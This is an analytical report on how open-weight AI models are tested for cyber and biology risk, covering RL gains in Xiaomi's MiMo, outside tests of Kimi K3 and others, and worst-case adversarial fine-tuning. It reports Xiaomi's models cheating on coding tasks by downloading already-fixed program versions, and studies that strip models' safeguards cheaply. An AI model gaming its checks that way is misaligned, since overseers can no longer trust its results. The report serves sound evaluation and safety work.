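Li and colleagues write that collecting and filtering a stronger model's runs can cost more than training on them. They name test environments, reliable demonstrations and access to strong teachers as the main constraints on this kind of work. They also report getting demonstrations from closed models despite the providers' restrictions, so testers can't assume that safeguards will stop even a small team from using a closed model as a teacher.

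### Why training reports can't isolate the effect of RL

Comparing model generations can be misleading about the effect of RL, because a new generation usually also has new data, a different size and new training methods, and often a changed architecture. *MiMo-V2.6* reports results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, where MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 58.4% at the start of RL, reached 72.6% during it and finished at 71.9%. About 39 of the 53 points gained between the two generations therefore came before RL, from some combination of broad pretraining, training on recorded agent runs and a short period of SFT.

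Xiaomi presents the new generation as a demonstration of scaled-up RL, but the scores of the two finished models don't show how much of the increase came from RL. Xiaomi reports no security test scores from the start of RL, so RL's share of the 80-point rise on the in-house test could be similar to its share of the rise in the coding score, or quite different.

Comparing Pro with Flash doesn't isolate the effect of RL either. Xiaomi spent almost three times as much on RL for Pro, but Pro also has more than three times as many parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens of general data, compared with 48 trillion for Flash. Any of these could explain a difference between the two models. Xiaomi ran some controlled comparisons on the large models, such as training with and without an extra grader for code, but these test different ways of doing RL, not whether RL beats other training.

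Developers also evaluate their own models. Xiaomi wrote the in-house security test, corrected CyberGym by its own method and ran the closed models it used for comparison. During training, its models had tried to cheat on coding tasks by downloading later versions of a program that already contained the fix. Xiaomi had an agent look for such shortcuts, and closed them until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the RL run, though this counts only the cheating that Xiaomi's own audits recognised.

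Outsiders could check part of this work because Xiaomi has published the small model as it stood after SFT, the training tasks with their verifiers, and its RL software. A university group could repeat the step from 31.3% to 47.0%, add the missing comparisons and test on tasks that Xiaomi didn't write. The release also makes RL easier for people with bad intentions. In OpenAI's test, the ability to run RL was one of the things that distinguished the imagined adversary.

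### What outside testers change

Government institutes, research groups and universities regularly test open models, and CAISI alone published five reports on Chinese ones between January 2025 and August 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a research organisation in Washington. Most outside tests use the model as its developer released it or with its refusals removed, so they don't measure what further training in the subject would add.

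García-Carrasco and colleagues tested twelve versions of Qwen models as released, to see whether a model that runs on a single graphics processor could reproduce software flaws without private code being sent to an outside company. The best versions succeeded in 21 of 30 runs. They included the 27- and 35-billion-parameter models that Li's group retrained, but this test alone doesn't show how much SFT could improve them. Differences of two or three runs mean little on such a small test, where the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 9-billion one by 14 to 12.

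AISI's July comparison of leading open models and Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 also used the models as released. Refusals did not affect Irregular's results, so only further training could have shown whether GLM-5.3 could learn to complete the scenarios it failed.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent closed models with strong cyber skills. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports some of the scores, including 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

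The comparison controlled for the models' willingness to attempt attacks better than most, because the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But TechInformed also reports that the way Moonshot's model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests, so their overall estimate for Kimi K3 rested on one benchmark and was less precise. The assessment describes the weights as still unpublished, and testers can't retrain a model without its weights. Testing this early shows how a new model performs in the week it appears, but not what it could do after six months of work by somebody else.

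Biology tests have concentrated on safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research institute RAND, said in an interview that her team had removed the safeguards from several open-weight models in a recent study and found this cheap and easy. She called the models' abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She did not mention training the models to be better at biology, so they seem to have had these abilities already.

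Guerra also said that extracting information is one small step in a long process, and that researchers find it very hard to test the risk from beginning to end. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed why, since models that scored well on written tests gave novices little measurable help. Retraining a model would not solve this problem, because researchers would still evaluate the retrained model with the same written tests.

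The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a broader study with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The researchers could get past the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tried. The study measured how easily they could do this and did not test how skilled the models could become.

### Worst-case testing since gpt-oss

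No developer or institute appears to have published another RL-based worst-case test since OpenAI's. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing adversarial retraining before release. That statement may date from as early as March 2026, and a company could have run such a test since then without publishing it.

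*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found little testing designed for open models. It proposed four approaches to evaluating them and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against those approaches. One family met all four, and most met none.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires studying it after malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives a reason. Even ordinary retraining can vary in length, method and many other ways, and testers have few shared tools or standards, so two teams could retrain the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions about its danger.

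Developers have begun to endorse worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls it a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework was written by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), which developed GLM-5.3. According to the framework, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The framework's account of the release does not mention a retraining test.

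A staged release gives testers time. Worst-case tests need more time than most because someone has to train the model before measuring it. With a few weeks of access to the weights of GLM-5.3, a partner could have attempted at least a short RL run.

Elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, however much retraining raises that bound. Tse and colleagues therefore go too far when they also claim that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound.

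Two of their other proposals would make worst-case tests more informative. They divide people who might misuse a model into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors with the means of a developer. Reporting a result for each group would answer METR's complaint that OpenAI's test showed little about adversaries with small budgets. They also want developers to test again whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially, which would include every new generation of an open model.

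The Singapore document cites a 2025 finding that removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biology skills through fine-tuning as adding protections only afterwards did. OpenAI filtered hazardous content from gpt-oss's training data, so the gpt-oss biology result may not hold for open models trained on unfiltered data.
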